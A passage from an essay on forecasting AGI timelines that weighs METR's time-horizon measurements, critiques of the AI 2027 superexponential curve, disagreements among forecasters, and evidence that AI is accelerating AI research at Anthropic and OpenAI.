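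Doublings may not be equally hard, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans between about two and thirty minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models moved through that easier range between GPT-4 and the systems of 2025, so a trend fitted to the whole period may overestimate how quickly the remaining doublings will come.

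METR has seen no sign of the growth slowing. It also found that, for models released up to March 2025, an exponential with a constant doubling time fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. These findings are a good reason to use an exponential for the next doubling or two, but a weaker reason to extend it over seven.

### How long a task is long enough?

None of these dates is a date for AGI until somebody says what horizon AGI requires. Yudkowsky's three-factor argument therefore applies here too. Measuring the horizon accounts for computation and knowledge together, but nobody has measured the threshold for AGI.

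The AI Futures Project, the group behind Kokotajlo's recent forecasts, makes this threshold an explicit input. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group calling METR's test the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. To use the test in the group's model, a forecaster must choose the horizon at which AI could take over all the coding at an AI company. Kokotajlo first chose three years of human work and later cut this to one. That change brings the date forward by about six months if the horizon doubles every four months, or eleven if it doubles every seven. Raising the threshold from one year to a thousand would add about ten doublings, or forty months at the faster rate. Because the horizon grows so quickly, these dates span a narrower range than Bio Anchors allows, but the threshold is still a guess.

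METR's own caveats make it hard to do better than guess when forecasting from its measurements. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can score, and the people it times have no previous knowledge of the project. Most jobs depend on that kind of knowledge and on dealing with other people. AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of using an automatic test. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

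*Research acceleration*, which draws on OpenAI's records of its own research staff, reports that by October 2026 the company's agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, whereas METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for another company's model seven months earlier. The agents' success rate varied widely with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that serves finished models.

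In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from such figures that METR's trend badly misrepresents real work. He thinks tests that can be scored automatically select for tidy problems, and that the gap between forecasts and reality is widening. From June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own tasks grew much more slowly than either METR's trend or the AI Futures Project's original scenario implied.

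Naam is right about the present gap, but if it stayed at a factor of five to eight, it would delay a given horizon by only two to three doublings, or about a year if each doubling takes four months. A much longer delay would require the gap to widen, and OpenAI's other figures give less support for that. In March its agents had completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, but by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. The length of task they could complete 23% of the time had therefore more than doubled in seven months. Neither result measures the agents' ability alone, because researchers may hand over harder work as the agents improve.

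### A curve that ignored its starting point

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become far more capable than people. One of the forecasting models behind it extrapolated METR's horizon, with a lot of weight on a "superexponential" curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

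A physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique that June, much of it about this curve. If the first doubling takes *T* months, *n* doublings take

*T* × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1

The result never exceeds 10*T*, however large *n* is. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite within 45 months, whatever its starting value.

| Starting horizon | Months to reach a working month, steady doubling | Months on the superexponential curve |
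|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 42 | 28 |
| About one second | 87 | 39 |

On this curve, making today's AI a thousand times worse delays the result by only 11 months, so the forecast depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than on METR's measurement. titotal also objected that the curve fitted the past badly.

The forecasters had two reasons for expecting doublings to speed up. An AI that could do anything a person can would have an infinite horizon, so the horizon must become infinite at some point if such an AI ever exists. It also seems plausible that someone who can manage a one-month project needs few extra skills to manage a two-month one. But neither argument implies that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last rather than 2% less, and at 2% the horizon would take 50*T*, or almost nineteen years, to become infinite.

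Lifland accepted several of titotal's corrections and revised the model, but he still thought some acceleration was likely. He also defended building explicit models, since the alternative is usually an intuition that nobody can inspect. This is a good defence, as titotal could find the problem only because Lifland and his colleagues had published their assumptions.

The curve soon proved too high. In August 2025, a commenter in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that it put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes. The highest score in the table above for a model released by December was 66 minutes. That month, the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model with one that put the full automation of coding roughly three or more years later, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research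 less before that point.

### Three people, much the same facts

In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue published in November 2023, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, compared their forecasts of when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people already did entirely remotely. All three followed the field closely and knew much the same facts about models, budgets and computing. Their median forecasts were four years away for Kokotajlo, thirteen for Cotra and forty for Erdil, or about 2027, 2036 and 2063.

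Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed mostly about what AI systems still lacked. Kokotajlo thought developers could turn language models into capable agents by scaling them up and training them on longer tasks. Erdil expected more obstacles between the systems of 2023 and ones that could do a whole job, and thought each could take a long time to overcome. Both expected computation and spending to keep growing, but this agreement did little to narrow the gap between their forecast dates.

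By spring 2025, Erdil had moved his forecast for AI that can do remote work about eighteen years earlier, to around 2045. Kokotajlo moved his forecast later and then back again. In August 2026 he gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace an AI company's human researchers would exist before 2029, and by November he expected it in 2027. This milestone differs slightly from the one in the dialogue, but his view has changed much less than Erdil's.

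Cotra's recent revisions concern nearer events. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that she concluded from her METR colleagues' latest findings that Anthropic had probably already passed the point its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

So three well-informed people, arguing from facts about AI, made forecasts 36 years apart. Yudkowsky would expect this, and it counts against anyone who rejects Humbali's rules and assumes that looking at the details will supply a date instead. Each of the three still had to judge how many abilities were missing, which nobody had measured.

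The disagreement was still more useful than an unexplained difference between two surveys. Kokotajlo and Erdil expected different things to happen along the way, so later events could count against one of them. Systems have since learned to do many of the longer tasks that made Erdil doubtful, and he has moved his forecast earlier by nearly two decades. This suggests that he had overestimated some of the obstacles, though it doesn't show that Kokotajlo's date is right.

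### Being wrong within a year

Forecasters who use measured abilities can make predictions that they can check soon. Cotra published some on 14 January 2026, when METR's measured time horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24 hours, with an 80% chance of less than 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and by March she called her software engineering forecasts much too conservative.

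Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In early 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt saw reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps with 8-hour horizons by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) noted that this hadn't happened. The horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024, but there had been no large jump.

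*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a forecast of a different measure that failed sooner. Researchers estimated how long a task models can complete without first writing out their reasoning. They fitted a trend to seven years of data, up to April 2026, and predicted that this horizon might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. The trend had gone wrong within five months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the paper puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes.

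*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) is the most systematic check. It compares the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened, and estimates that progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026, after more data arrived. They graded their own work, and the result depends on how they group the predictions. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories had already given 75% in February, though they thought this was a worse measure.

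At 65% of the scenario's pace, its rapid transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. This is a modest error for a forecast of AGI. The record so far also gives outsiders some reason to take the forecasters' next forecast seriously, which Yudkowsky's private sense of the date can't do. *AI 2027* did fairly well by his own test of bold, correct predictions about the nearer future, though its predictions consistently put too much progress too early.

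But these predictions mostly test the trend. A forecaster could predict next year's horizon perfectly and still have no idea whether AGI requires a horizon of a month or a century. To check the threshold, we would have to look at what AI does when companies rely on it, such as whether research goes faster.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Whether AI speeds up research affects the date, because a constant doubling time assumes that progress will continue at its current pace. If AI improves the research that produces better AI, the pace should rise, as Davidson's model and Yudkowsky's objection to Kurzweil both assume.

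The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that index scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration, and judged that by October 2026 most of it was due to AI.

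The result is less solid than the interval suggests. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the score's yearly gain rose from about 15 points to about 29, but that the new pace could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how hard the test questions are assumed to be. METR's estimate that AI accounts for around 80% of the current acceleration was explicitly a guess. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

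Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. That figure comes from an informal poll and may well be too high. Even if it is accurate, research wouldn't go 12 times as fast, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run and companies have a limited number of chips.

OpenAI's index shows a smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives OpenAI's figure for progress since August 2025 as 16.4 points a year, only 17% faster than Epoch AI's 14 since late 2024. The companies use different versions of the index, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they are a reason to be cautious about applying Anthropic's figure to the whole field.

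METR's assessment had a large effect on the AI Futures Project. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated how much of the speed-up came from AI. If progress is *a* times as fast as before and AI causes a share *s* of the increase, the speed-up from AI alone is

1 + *s* × (*a* − 1)

With *a* at 1.9 and *s* at 0.8, this comes to about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. They now all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They use the term for AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

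They used several methods, including these:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending recent growth in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |

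The four dates fall within about a year and a half of each other, but they aren't independent, because they rely heavily on evidence from Anthropic. If that company's recent progress was unusual, most of the dates will be wrong. The second method also requires someone to decide how good at choosing research directions an AI must be before it can replace the researchers. In METR's November tests, models failed to design a single useful evaluation, which suggests that this skill was still weak in at least some kinds of research.

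Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed that the evidence pointed to earlier dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thought some people were overreacting to a finding they should mostly have expected. METR's range is consistent with both views. If progress is 1.1 times as fast as before, the speed-up from AI is 8%, which would hardly change the forecast. If progress is 2.9 times as fast, the speed-up is about 2.5-fold, well above the figure that led Kokotajlo and his colleagues to expect a superhuman AI researcher within fourteen months.
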